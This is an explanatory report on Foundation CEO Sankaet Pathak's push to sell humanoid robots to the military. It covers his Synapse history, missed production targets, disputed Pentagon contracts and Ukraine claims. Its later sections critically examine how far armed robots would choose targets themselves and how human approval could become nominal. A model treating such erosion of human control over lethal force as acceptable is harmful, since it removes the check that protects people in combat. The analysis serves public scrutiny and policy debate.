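# Sankaet Pathak's public case for humanoid robots in war

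## Who is Sankaet Pathak, and where has he made his case?

Sankaet Pathak is the co-founder and chief executive of Foundation Future Industries (Foundation), a San Francisco company that makes a humanoid robot named Phantom. A humanoid robot is roughly the size and shape of a person, usually with two arms and two legs. Phantom's first real job was in a car factory, but Pathak also wants armed forces to use it, at first mostly for carrying and inspecting things and later with weapons. He has made that case in interviews since early 2025. His position is unusual in the industry. NewsNation's October 2025 report *AI-powered soldiers* presents Foundation as breaking with large robotics firms that have pledged not to weaponize their machines.

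The first model, Phantom MK-1, is 5 feet 9 inches tall (about 1.75 metres), weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms) and carries up to 44 pounds (20 kilograms), according to Sacra's company profile, *Foundation*. Pathak puts the real payload limit above 40 kilograms in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, the transcript of an episode of the technology podcast TechFirst. The design depends on its actuators, the motor-and-gearbox units that serve as muscles. Their gearboxes have very little friction, so a person can push an arm back against its motor without breaking anything, and the motors stay cool enough to run for long periods. But joints that move so freely are hard to stop at an exact point, so Phantom has to use cameras to correct its movements. The fingers of its first hands only open and close together; in late 2025 Foundation was building a more human hand with tendons. At the car plant the robot stays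 within a small area, so it can run off a power cable. After Foundation showed the machine at Newsweek's offices in New York in November 2025, Miller (2025) wrote in *Ultimate Warrior?* that the demonstration "showed there is still a ways to go".

### Synapse

Pathak grew up in Rajasthan, India, and studied at the University of Memphis. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, he told Asplund that he began writing code at about 12 and did his graduate work in electrical engineering. He said he started a software company only because nobody would fund the hardware company he had in mind.

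That software company was Synapse, which he founded in 2014 with Bryan Keltner, another Memphis alumnus. The fullest account of it is *The spectacular Synapse collapse*, a Fortune feature by Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025). Many financial apps offer savings accounts but aren't banks, so they need a bank to hold their customers' money. Synapse connected these apps to banks, and its most important partner bank was Evolve, in Arkansas. Synapse raised about $50 million from investors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

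The partnership broke down in September 2023. Synapse told Evolve that it had found discrepancies of around $13 million in accounts holding customer funds. Evolve replied that Synapse was in breach of contract, and Evolve withheld more than $40 million in payments. Synapse then learned that Mercury, its largest customer, would move over $3 billion in deposits out of Synapse and work with Evolve directly. Pathak laid off about 40% of the staff within days, and in April 2024 Synapse filed for bankruptcy. A prospective buyer, the payments company TabaPay, had been willing to help cover the gap in customer funds but withdrew once the size of the gap became clear. In May the bankruptcy court removed Synapse's management from decision-making, citing "gross" mismanagement. More than $200 million of customers' money was frozen, and the court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $95 million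 was missing. One customer of the savings app Yotta, who had deposited $280,000 from selling her house, learned that she would get back $500.

Pathak puts most of the blame on Evolve. He says the bank poached Mercury to cut out the middleman, and that the shortfall comes from differences between the two companies' records and from fees Evolve took out of customer accounts. He has also alleged that Evolve moved nearly $50 million too much when Mercury's deposits left Synapse. Evolve's spokesperson told Fortune that this account is "simply not true", that the bank gave Synapse a year's notice that it planned to leave, and that only Synapse could keep accurate ledgers of whose money was where. Mercury investigated the $50 million claim and said it found no evidence for it.

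Neither account fits the known facts very well. Money was also missing at Synapse's other partner banks, which Evolve's fees do not easily explain. But Yotta, which had good reason to be angry with Synapse, sued Evolve and accused it of fraud. Pathak himself conceded in a September 2023 letter to Evolve that Synapse might have "incorrectly received" $3.25 million from customer accounts. As of March 2025, nobody had paid for the full reconciliation that might settle the matter, and federal prosecutors were conducting a criminal investigation. Pathak said they had not contacted him.

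Pathak told Fortune that he would not have run Synapse differently. He drew the lesson that "people fail, and systems run by people fail", so machines should do most of the work. A former employee rejected this and blamed Pathak's specific decisions, calling Synapse "a gambler".

### The founding of Foundation

Foundation was started in April 2024, the month of the bankruptcy filing. PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?* described it as about two months old when news of its fundraising came out that June. Pathak's co-founders were Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi. He has described LeBlanc as ex-military and Sethi as an "ex-Pentagon person". Sethi also co-founded Tribe Capital, the venture firm that led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million in August 2024.

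The round drew criticism from people who had followed Synapse. In American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*, Todd Baker of Columbia University found it incredible that investors would back "someone who just walked away from the bomb crater he created". Michele Alt, a financial services adviser, thought Pathak was unlikely to be personally liable for Synapse's debts, though he might face legal sanctions if it turned out he had committed fraud or broken the law there.

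Foundation built a working robot quickly, partly by buying technology. Pathak told Koetsier that it acquired an AI research lab in Munich and a hardware company that made the actuators, then hired engineers from Tesla, SpaceX, Boston Dynamics and the humanoid maker 1X. The robot deployed at the car plant in 2025 was a human-shaped upper body on wheels, and a version with legs followed the same year. Jain reported for Reuters that Eric Trump, a son of the US president, invested in early 2026 and became chief strategy adviser. By then the company had Pentagon research contracts, which The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* valued at $24 million.

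Pathak has since fired LeBlanc, who sued him and the company in Los Angeles on 2 December 2026. According to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026), a local report that draws on court records, LeBlanc calls Pathak a "serial fraudster". He says he was fired for raising concerns about missed payroll and about company money that went into a $4.6 million house for Pathak. Court documents describe that money as a loan that Pathak, then the only board member, authorized to himself in August 2025. According to the complaint, Pathak's stated grounds for firing LeBlanc were "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud". These are accusations on both sides, and the case is only days old.

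### The Moon, Mars and the military

Pathak's stated reason for working with armed forces starts with his goal of building in space. He named the company after Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose story spans hundreds of years, and published a "master plan" on its website that ends with a city-sized base on the Moon. Working backwards from that goal, he told Koetsier that people cannot do construction work in space, so robots must. Thousands of robots would first have to show that they can build a settlement somewhere remote on Earth, such as Antarctica. That trial would cost billions of dollars, so Foundation needs billions in profit, which requires a robot that sells in large numbers.

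Pathak told Asplund that at the start he "only wanted to do defense", because he could think of no better place to teach robots how to build cities on another planet. When Foundation began working with the Department of Defense, the first jobs on offer were in maintenance and logistics. Factories have the same jobs, so the company decided to serve both the military and factories. Pathak gave Newsweek much the same reasoning in November 2025, saying that defense work means building, maintaining and safeguarding infrastructure, all of which a settlement on another planet would need.

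Pathak's case also has a commercial side. In theCUBE's *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries* (2025), a video interview with John Furrier, he said that defense and industrial customers place large orders for fairly structured work, and that the profits would pay for his larger goal. He doubted that anyone would have funded the company if he had asked for money just to build a civilization on Mars.

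Pathak had said that he could not build a city on Mars without learning to build, maintain "and defend" it. Koetsier, one of his interviewers, asked what it would be defended against, since there is not much there. Pathak answered that there would be an American city and a Chinese one. He then said he had been more interested in the fact that the Department of Defense builds a great deal of infrastructure in remote places, a skill he wanted to learn.

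Koetsier accepted this, but it is a much narrower claim than the one he had asked about. Learning to build in remote places is a good reason to work with military engineers, but not to arm robots. The rival Chinese city might have supplied a reason to arm them, but it got only one sentence. Pathak's argument for armed robots therefore has to depend on other reasons, chiefly saving soldiers' lives and deterring enemies.

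He may also have adopted those reasons partly from his co-founders. In the podcast he contrasted his own "philosophical" interest with that of LeBlanc and Sethi, who were "much more passionate about it", and said that in *their* opinion one should work hard to give the US military smarter tools. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, a summary of his Forbes column on Foundation, quotes the same line as Pathak's own explanation of why robots belong on the battlefield. The difference is small, since Pathak endorsed the view himself a few minutes later. By 2026 he was presenting the argument about danger as his own. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* quotes him telling CNBC that replacing jobs too dangerous for people is "the highest net good" that robotics can offer.

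### Interviews and posts

Some interviewers questioned him much more closely than others. Furrier congratulated him at the beginning and the end, and passed over safety, saying they need not "drill down unless you want to". Asplund knew the business well and asked why investors would be wrong to think that Figure, a rival with far more money, had already won. But he introduced Synapse only as "the prototypical banking-as-a-service company", and neither of them mentioned its bankruptcy. Koetsier was warm too, but he asked directly about triggers and how autonomous the robots would be.

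In 2026 his appearances turned towards war and politics. A Reuters video report in March covered surveillance and battlefield logistics, according to Evertiq's *Humanoid robots and the future battlefield?* (2026). A short Semafor article on 3 April brought up his previous startup. On 23 April, according to The Standing's *Pentagon awards $24M humanoid-robot contract to Foundation Future Industries* (2026), he appeared with Eric Trump on *Mornings with Maria*. Fox Business covered the appearance in *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. Common Dreams collected angry reactions to it, nearly all about the president's son and a government contract rather than robots. In NDTV's *From Ajmer To Us* in June, Pathak dismissed worries about the militarisation of humanoids.

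The latest of these interviews, with Fox News Digital in August 2026, was about border patrol. Pathak said Foundation was in talks with almost every national security body, including the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). When the reporters checked this with DHS, a spokesperson said the department had no agreements, pilots or active prime contracts with the company (*Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, 2026, a repost of the interview). Two days later, Wilkins (2026) covered the story in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* and judged any contracts to be "a ways off".

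| Date | Outlet | Format | Main subject | How searching the questions were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Asplund for Sacra | Written interview | Factories, AI, rivals | Informed on business; nothing on the ethics of weapons |
| 7 March 2025 | Schwartz and Garfinkle in Fortune | Magazine feature | Synapse | The most searching; set his account against those of Evolve and former staff |
| 20 June 2025 | theCUBE | Video, 25 minutes | Factory work, large fleets | Friendly throughout |
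| October 2025 | NewsNation | News report | Robots for combat | Contrasted Foundation with rivals that refuse to arm robots |
| 28 November 2025 | Miller in Newsweek | Magazine article | Battlefield, Moon and Mars | Saw the robot at work and found it well short of the ambition |
| US Thanksgiving 2025 | Koetsier on TechFirst | Podcast; also a Forbes column | The company, then military use | Warm, with a few direct questions; the column raised ethical doubts |
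| March 2026 | Reuters | Video report | Surveillance and logistics | No challenge mentioned in Evertiq's summary |
| 3 April 2026 | Semafor | Short article | Front-line plans | Raised his previous startup |
| 23 April 2026 | Fox Business | Television, with Eric Trump | Pentagon contract, China | Largely promotional |
| May 2026 | CNBC | Interview | Dangerous jobs | Known through the answer that eWeek quotes |
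| June 2026 | NDTV | Video interview | Robots in military operations | Raised militarisation, which he dismissed |
| August 2026 | Fox News Digital | Interview | Border surveillance | Checked his account with DHS |

CNET (October 2025), TIME (March 2026), Business Insider (April 2026) and WIRED (around mid-2026) also covered him or his company. The local press had grown sceptical by November, when Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported that federal records and experts' accounts conflict with Foundation's claims about its contracts and battlefield deployments.

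Pathak's posts on X add almost nothing to his public case for humanoid robots in war. Schwartz and Garfinkle mention that he posted "screeds" against Evolve on X and LinkedIn, but quote none of them. No verifiable post by him about robots in war has turned up.

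## What has he promised, to whom, and by when?

Pathak tends to give interviewers exact numbers and dates, which makes many of his forecasts possible to check. The table compares the main ones with what had happened by early December 2026.

| When | Told to | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Asplund | Thousands of robots in 2026, tens of millions within five years | Missed, if he meant Foundation's own robots |
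| November 2025 | Koetsier | More than 40 robots in 2025 | No independent count |
| November 2025 | Koetsier | A "decent shot" at 10,000 in 2026 | About 10 deployed by September |
| November 2025 | Koetsier | 40,000 in 2027 | Not yet due |
| May 2026 | CNBC | Phantom 2 in Ukraine during 2026 | No report of it |
| May 2026 | CNBC | Phantom on US front lines in 12 to 18 months | Due between mid-2027 and late 2027 |
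| July 2026 | WIRED | News about arming the robots within "the next couple of months" | No weapon announced |

### Production

The earliest forecast is the hardest to judge because it is unclear which robots Pathak meant. Asplund asked what Foundation would look like in five years if everything went right, and Pathak answered that people would see thousands of "these robots" the next year and hundreds of thousands the year after. He then spoke of humanoids in general. Thousands in 2026 was far too high a forecast for Foundation but a cautious one for the whole industry. Pathak himself said that some Chinese companies had already shipped more than a thousand robots, and The Next Web cites a Goldman Sachs projection of 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026.

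His later numbers were plainly about his own company. When he spoke to Koetsier in November 2025, Foundation had two robots at work in the car plant and was preparing to ship 10 to 15 more. Pathak expected to finish the year with more than 40, compared with a planned 100. He thought he could still reach 10,000 in 2026, though he called the plan "exceptionally hard". He expected to build a couple of hundred robots in the first quarter, perhaps a thousand in the second, and then about 5,000 "in Q3 and Q4". The year's total passes 10,000 if he meant 5,000 in each of the last two quarters, but is only about 6,200 if he meant 5,000 for the two together.

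People would do most of the assembly by hand. Pathak said companies that automate too early build wrong assumptions into their machines, a lesson his head of manufacturing had brought from Tesla. This is a sensible way to run a small workshop, and in late 2025 Foundation had one manufacturing cell beside its San Francisco design studio. But making 5,000 robots a quarter would mean building about 55 a day, seven days a week.

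Foundation leases a robot for $100,000 a year, so 10,000 robots would bring in $1 billion a year. For the following year, Pathak forecast $5 billion from 40,000 robots. That works if the 40,000 are added to the previous year's 10,000, since 40,000 leases alone would bring in $4 billion. It also fits the target of 50,000 robots by the end of 2027 reported by The Next Web. Going from 40 robots to 10,000 is a 250-fold increase, and going from 40 to 50,000 is a 1,250-fold one. The Next Web gives the 250-fold figure for the whole two-year plan, which understates the planned increase by a factor of five.

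Paying for the robots was a bigger problem than selling them. The same article puts the unit cost at about $150,000. If that is what it costs to make a Phantom, 10,000 of them would cost $1.5 billion, most of it spent before the rent came in. Sacra puts Foundation's total funding at about $21 million, enough for about 140 robots. The company was seeking another $500 million. Pathak had told Asplund that companies die when they raise too much money before they ship a product, and that he would be prouder to scale up on less than $100 million. That may be good advice for designing a robot, but at $150,000 each, Foundation would need more than that to build thousands of robots to lease out.

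By the time he spoke to CNBC in May 2026, Pathak was planning for "thousands" of robots that year, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. In September, a photo caption in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026) put the number deployed so far at around 10. That is about a thousandth of the 2026 target, and fewer than the 12 to 17 robots that customers would have had if all the shipments Pathak described in November 2025 had gone out. Foundation may have built more robots than it deployed, but no reliable total has turned up.

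Mass production was still in preparation in November 2026, judging by the headline of a Russian report, *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026). By then Foundation had run short of cash. It failed to pay its staff on 30 October, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026).

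Pathak next made promises to his employees, in emails that Reuters quoted in *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (Jeans, 2026). On 8 November he called the missed payroll "a timing issue, not an existential one", because he expected $150 million from Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate. Four days later he described a long-term partnership, including a joint venture to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. Base confirmed only that it was considering an investment. Pathak also told staff that his $4.6 million loan from the company had "no relationship to the current cash situation", since the company had agreed to it in August 2025. That is hard to accept, because the loan came to more than a fifth of all the money Foundation is known to have raised, and the company could not spend it on wages until he repaid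 it.

Foundation Future Industries announced new directors in a press release on 7 December. One of them will lead work on a financial plan for 2027. The release gives no production target and does not mention Base. It names Dmitriy Chebotarev of Vosht Capital as the company's largest investor.

### Phantom 2

Foundation Future Industries delivered its second robot late. The Next Web reported in spring 2026 that Phantom 2, or MK-2, was due within the month, but the company dates the launch to November. The company says the robot is 6 feet tall, weighs about 195 pounds and can carry 200 pounds for sustained periods. That is more than four times the MK-1's stated payload, whereas Pathak had said in May that it would double.

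The MK-1 also wasn't waterproof and didn't have enough battery life for long use in the field. The new model was supposed to fix both problems, but the company's December release doesn't mention either. According to the release, new AI software called Cortex II comes next and will turn "a strong machine into a capable worker". So by the company's description, the November launch mainly delivered better hardware. Pathak had told Koetsier a year earlier that once the robot had better hands, everything left would be "a pure AI and data problem".

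### From logistics to weapons

The military jobs Pathak described also changed. In early 2025 he talked about maintenance and logistics. By October NewsNation was presenting Phantom as a robot designed for combat, and Pathak called it a "first line of defense".

He connected the two a month later on Koetsier's podcast. He started with dull work that the military has trouble hiring for, such as inspecting drones. Then he said a robot should be the first body in when soldiers have to enter a place without knowing what is inside. Koetsier pointed out that most of these jobs involved moving, checking and building things, not pulling a trigger. Pathak replied that at some point they probably would involve that too. If the first robot in is docile, he said, the enemy will not come out of hiding, so it has to be "first body in and deadly". He added that Foundation was already in the process of doing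 its first pilot for "building-breaching type operations", meaning forced entry into a building that an enemy may hold.

Some of his staff saw this as a change of direction. A former employee told Focal News that "nobody was comfortable" with the move into weaponry and that at least two people quit over it. Pathak has said he wanted to work only on defense from the start. Both may be right, since he could have had military plans while his engineers joined to build factory robots. But the company's latest account, a December press release, fits neither version very well. In it, Pathak says the mission is "unchanged" and that Foundation exists to build "the best heavy industrial robots in the world".

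In February 2026 the company was in talks with officials tied to President Trump about a larger military role for its robots, possibly with weapons, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026). Its existing contracts covered research, logistics and equipment manufacturing. In May it released footage of Phantom loading a mortar. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), in the Washington Post, says the robot "moves gingerly" in the footage. In a July demonstration for visitors, the robot failed to complete the same task in 15 minutes, Focal News reports. Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a laundry-robot company, watched a video of the mortar demonstration and asked why anyone would use a humanoid for a job that an automatic turret could do.

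*The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Pathak told WIRED that same month that Foundation would unveil something related to arming its robots in a "couple of months", which from July would have meant September. No such weapon had appeared by early December, and the MK-2 announcement mentions mines, ports and construction sites but no weapon. In November, Jeans described Foundation as a maker of "gun-carrying" robot soldiers but did not name a gun or a customer.

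Pathak could meet his forecast of US front-line deployment within 12 to 18 months without arming a single Phantom, because a robot that carries boxes to a forward position would count as deployed on the front line. A robot that can break into a defended building and fight there is much harder to make. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the gap between what the market expects and what the technology can do is "a decade or even more". Pathak told Semafor in April that his schedule was to "validate this year and scale next year".

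### The Pentagon contracts

Most reports cite $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Such contracts pay a company to study or test a technology and are not orders for robots. According to The Next Web, these cover feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and handling weapons. The sum is small for the defense industry. In March 2026 Anduril won an Army contract worth $20 billion over ten years, more than 800 times as much.

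It's not clear that Foundation has $24 million in contracts. According to eWeek, NBC Bay Area reviewed federal contracting data in February and found at least $18 million. In April the Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo announced that Foundation had "just secured" a $24 million contract. But Focal News reported in November that federal spending records show no such award to Foundation. They show four contracts worth $3.22 million in total, all held by Boardwalk Robotics, a company Foundation bought. Focal News also mentions an award that IHMC, Boardwalk's research partner, won a year before the Fox broadcast. That award was apparently of similar size, so the $24 million may be IHMC's.

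The two readings of the federal data are hard to reconcile. NBC may have counted the most that each contract could pay, or work that Foundation shares with partners, but nobody has published a contract-by-contract list that would settle it. The Next Web had already reported that Foundation inherited some of its contracts when it bought Boardwalk, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million. Wilkins reports that the whole $24 million came with that purchase, in 2024. If so, the contracts were not new in April 2026. The safest conclusion is that Foundation has some research money from the armed forces, at least $3 million of it through Boardwalk, and that no source shows an order for robots in quantity.

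### Eric Trump and Senator Warren

Eric Trump's role made these contracts a political matter. He is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser, and his father's administration runs the department that awards the contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called them "corruption in plain sight" and asked, "Is the Pentagon a cash machine for Trump's kids?" A Foundation spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump invested before becoming an adviser, and that he and the company both want to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Jeans quotes him saying on television in April that he got involved to help the US beat China in humanoids.

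The spokesperson's reply doesn't help much, because an investor stands to gain from Pentagon contracts whether or not he also gives advice. Foundation has a better answer if the whole $24 million came with Boardwalk in 2024, since the armed forces would then have awarded the money to a different company before Donald Trump returned to office. But Foundation could then no longer claim to have just won a large contract, and the answer wouldn't cover later decisions, such as whether the administration pays Foundation to arm its robots. No source shows that Trump influenced an award.

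There are similar questions about Base Group, the hoped-for rescuer, which has done business with the Trump Organization since at least 2017, when a Base subsidiary agreed to import wine from the Trump family's vineyard. In August 2026 the two announced a golf course in South Korea. That month Democratic senators asked Base whether a $2 million payment to the Trump Organization in 2025 was connected to Base's efforts to get relief from US aluminium tariffs. Base did not address the matter when Reuters asked about it.

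### The Ukraine test

In February 2026 Foundation said it had sent two MK-1 robots to Ukraine, calling this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. The company said the US government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part. The Next Web reported that the robots did only support work, such as supply runs and reconnaissance. Pathak told CNBC that the tests had proved Phantom could make supply pickups that now endanger soldiers. Even on this account, the robots were of limited use because they had a small payload and short battery life and weren't waterproof.

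The account may be untrue. Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, said the robots never crossed into Ukraine, according to Focal News. Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place there. Mike LeBlanc, Pathak's co-founder, has since conceded by email that he had not meant to imply that any demonstration took place, Focal News reports.

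Focal News is a small local outlet and its report is unsigned, but it names a witness and an organisation that would have known. LeBlanc's email is also strong evidence, because it went against the interests of a company he still helped to run when the report appeared. Pathak's statement is harder to explain, because he said that the robots had been sent and also that the tests had proved something. No reply from him has turned up. Some outlets kept reporting the deployment as fact, and Wilkins did so three days after the Focal News story.

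### General Motors

LeBlanc had withdrawn a company claim once before. In June 2024, CNBC reported that Foundation's fundraising materials said General Motors (GM) had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million purchase order. At Foundation's later price, that amount would lease 3,000 robots for a year.

GM denied all of it. Its spokesman Darryll Harrison said in a statement carried by NECN that GM had "never had an agreement of any kind with the company" and that claims to the contrary were "fabricated". GM had met Foundation's executives a few times, but it had not let the company collect data in its factories, had not agreed to order robots and was not planning to invest. LeBlanc confirmed this and said he was embarrassed that the materials existed, though he defended the engineering as "really incredible". Foundation did get its robots into a car factory the following year, but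 Pathak did not name the carmaker to either Asplund or Koetsier.

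## How much does he say the robots will decide for themselves?

Pathak says a person will decide where an armed Phantom goes and what it shoots at, while the robot works out how to move. But the AI he has described for factory work splits the job between person and robot differently. No interviewer is known to have asked him how well the rule would work in combat.

### From a request to a movement

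In early 2025 Pathak told Asplund that the robot's AI has two main parts. One is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can describe the robot's surroundings and plan a task. The other is an action model, which turns the plan into movement. He explained the design with the request "Bring me something healthy to eat":

1. The language model considers what is in the room and settles on an apple.
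2. It writes a list of steps, which Pathak calls a recipe: pick up the apple, carry it and place it on the table. The recipe gives coordinates for the apple and the table.
3. The action model works out the movements for each step. To pick up the apple, it moves the right hand from one position to another, closes the grip and lifts.

Pathak thought the first part was becoming a commodity. Foundation could take Llama, Meta's open language model, and train it a little further to write recipes. But nobody sold a good action model, so the company spent much of its time building one. Foundation uses "state-based models", which he considers far more efficient when there is little training data. In robotics, that term usually means a model that works from a compact description of the situation, such as the positions of joints and objects, instead of raw camera images.

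The person in this example never mentioned an apple, so the software chose the object as well as the movements. That is harmless in a kitchen. But if a soldier could give an armed robot an equally vague order, such as to deal with any threat in the building, the same kind of software would choose the target.

### "Just a data problem"

Pathak dates the opportunity in robotics to 2022. Before then, he said, engineers had a robot take a picture, used software to label what was in it, and wrote code to control what the robot did. That worked only if someone arranged the surroundings to suit the machine, for example by making sure boxes always arrived in the same spot and people stayed away.

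Then transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, kept improving as developers made them larger. Pathak concluded that a single model could learn the whole path from what a robot senses to what it does. Motors, cameras and chips had also become cheap and reliable. That left robotics as "not a hardware problem, not an AI problem, but just a data problem".

The data is hard to get. Tesla can collect it from cars that people drive, but Pathak pointed out that this covers only roads. He said a robot that can't work by itself is no use to a factory, so nobody will keep one just to record data. He proposed starting with the dull, repetitive jobs that workers keep quitting, collecting data from those, and gradually adding others. He expected it to take "probably a decade" to gather enough for a foundation model, meaning a model that can handle many tasks.

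That would be around 2035, which fits poorly with his forecast of Phantoms on US front lines by late 2027. A robot that enters unknown buildings needs general ability much more than one that repeatedly moves the same car part. Recordings from a car plant also include no examples of armed people hiding in dark rooms. The two dates are compatible only if the first robots at the front do simple jobs or if people control them closely.

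Pathak's ten-year estimate is close to that of one of his critics. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer at MIT, told Will Knight of WIRED that humanoids would need more than ten years to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar settings. Brooks mentioned rubble on stairs and blocked doors as obstacles for a combat robot. But another roboticist, who knows Foundation and asked not to be named, told Knight that sending humanoids through the door first was so close to feasible that he was surprised nobody had done it yet.

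### Teleoperation

Until the models are good enough, Pathak wants people to back them up by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot from a distance. He told Asplund that the robot should work by itself as much as possible. When its model makes a mistake, a person takes over and corrects it so that the customer's production line doesn't stop. Foundation then labels the recording of the correction and uses it to train the model, which should make the mistake less common.

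He rejected running a large fleet by teleoperation alone. A robot working around the clock would need three operators, one per shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators, which he called "a logistical nightmare". If one person could look after 20 robots and step in only when one got stuck, 1,500 operators would be enough. The saving depends on how often people have to step in, and Foundation is not known to have published that figure.

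A factory gains little from a robot that needs a full-time operator, because it still has to pay someone for every shift, but an army might want one because the operator can sit somewhere safe. Staffing would still be a problem for a large robot force. Pathak told Koetsier that a US military with 100,000 working robots could end many wars before they start. With one operator per robot and three shifts a day, those robots would need 300,000 operators.

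### What visitors saw

The demonstrations show little about how much Phantom can do alone. In Orrall's *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, a report for CNET, the reporter put on a virtual-reality headset that tracked his hands, and the robot copied his movements. It punched, walked, danced and fell over. Software presumably handled some of the balancing, since hand tracking can't control where a robot puts its feet, but a person chose what it did.

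The following month, at Newsweek's offices, the company showed a robot that can walk at nearly 4 miles per hour, according to Miller. Pathak said there that "step one" was for the robots to do anything humans do. No robot is known to have completed a useful task without help at either demonstration.

Foundation often portrays its robots as acting autonomously, as other humanoid companies do, according to WIRED. Robert Griffin, who has been a technical adviser to Boardwalk and works at its research partner, IHMC, said it is difficult to separate what humanoids can do now from what they might do later. Eric Trump has described robots that fist-bump visitors and follow their commands, but a hidden operator could also make them do that.

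The best evidence of autonomy is probably the two robots that Pathak said were working three shifts a day in the car plant, though it isn't known how often a person had to take over.

### "Autonomous on how, but not on what"

When Pathak mentioned the breaching pilot, Koetsier asked whether the robots would be fully autonomous, partly autonomous, or controlled by someone in virtual reality. Pathak said they would work like today's drones, which are "autonomous on how, but not on what". The machine handles the manoeuvring, and a person decides where it goes and where it shoots. Koetsier replied that the future of war was video games, Pathak agreed, and they moved on.

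A month earlier, he had told NewsNation that AI would flag targets, chart paths and calculate trajectories, and that humans would make the final decision to use a weapon. Tomorrow's World Today quotes his promise to keep "a human in the loop" for mission-critical decisions. That phrase normally means that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, but "mission-critical" doesn't specify which actions need approval. He also told NewsNation that air, land and sea warfare "would be autonomous", which contradicts the rule that humans decide when to use a weapon, unless he meant only that the machines would move by themselves.

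The line between how and what is fairly clear for a drone in open sky. Inside a building, "where to go" involves many small choices, such as which door to open first or whether to follow someone who runs. An operator who makes all of them has to give the robot their full attention, but leaving them to the robot means it partly decides where to go.

Pathak's plans for groups of robots make it even less clear which decisions humans would make and which the robots would. He told Asplund that he wants "fleet coherence", in which many robots share a goal and constantly update each other on their progress. If one robot is finishing the only hospital a Martian city needs, the others don't start another. He compared this to an ant colony. Robots that divided up a building's rooms this way would be choosing where to go, although Pathak hasn't proposed using fleet coherence in a raid.

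### Inside a building

Koetsier didn't ask what happens if the radio link fails. Walls weaken radio signals and an enemy can jam them, so a robot in a defended building could easily lose contact with its operator. Under a strict reading of Pathak's rule, it would then have to stop, and it couldn't walk back outside unless the operator had approved a retreat in advance. But Pathak had just said that a "docile" robot would be no good as the first body in, and a robot standing still is docile. The enemy could also take its weapon. If the robot kept fighting, it would be choosing its own targets.

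Koetsier also didn't ask what a person's approval is worth when the machine picks out the targets, which seems to be the plan from what Pathak told NewsNation. Suppose a Phantom's cameras show five people in a smoky room and its software marks one as armed. The operator has a second or two to look at a screen and press a button. The operator makes the final decision about a target the software chose, and the software may have mistaken a phone for a pistol or missed the person who really had one.

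Operators' approval is a real check only if they have enough time, can see the whole scene, and sometimes refuse. Pathak is not known to have addressed any of these conditions. His argument that a humanoid can be precise about "who in that building you're going after" also depends on them.

### Less teleoperation, less control?

The Next Web sees a conflict between Foundation's statement that operators will keep final authority over lethal decisions and its aim to "reduce teleoperation needs over time". It argues that a system which learns to operate more independently with each version is moving towards the autonomous weapons that many governments want to regulate. The article includes no reply from Foundation, and none has turned up elsewhere.

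Pathak's rule suggests the reply that only the robots' movement becomes more independent. A robot can get better at climbing stairs without gaining any authority to shoot. This is a good but limited answer to the objection, which treats movement and targeting as one thing.

But the objection still has some merit. The robots are meant to need less help so that each operator can supervise more of them, which leaves less time for each decision to shoot. And if Foundation recorded each time an operator approved or refused a target, as it records corrections in factories, it would be collecting the data needed to automate that decision. There is no evidence that it plans to do this, but Pathak hasn't ruled it out.

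### Directive 3000.09

The Next Web also makes the common mistake of saying that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), never uses that phrase. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 said that the directive doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

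Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it. "Appropriate" judgment could mean approving every shot or a commander's decision to send the robot in.

The directive is more exact about who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find them, point them out and time the shot. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. With a few exceptions, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The table applies these definitions to an armed robot clearing a building.

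| Arrangement | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects one person; the robot aims and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software flags several people; the operator selects one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator tells the robot to shoot anyone with a rifle | Autonomous, because this names a general class of targets | Yes |
| The robot selects and shoots people; the operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because the exceptions for such weapons cover only attacks on equipment |

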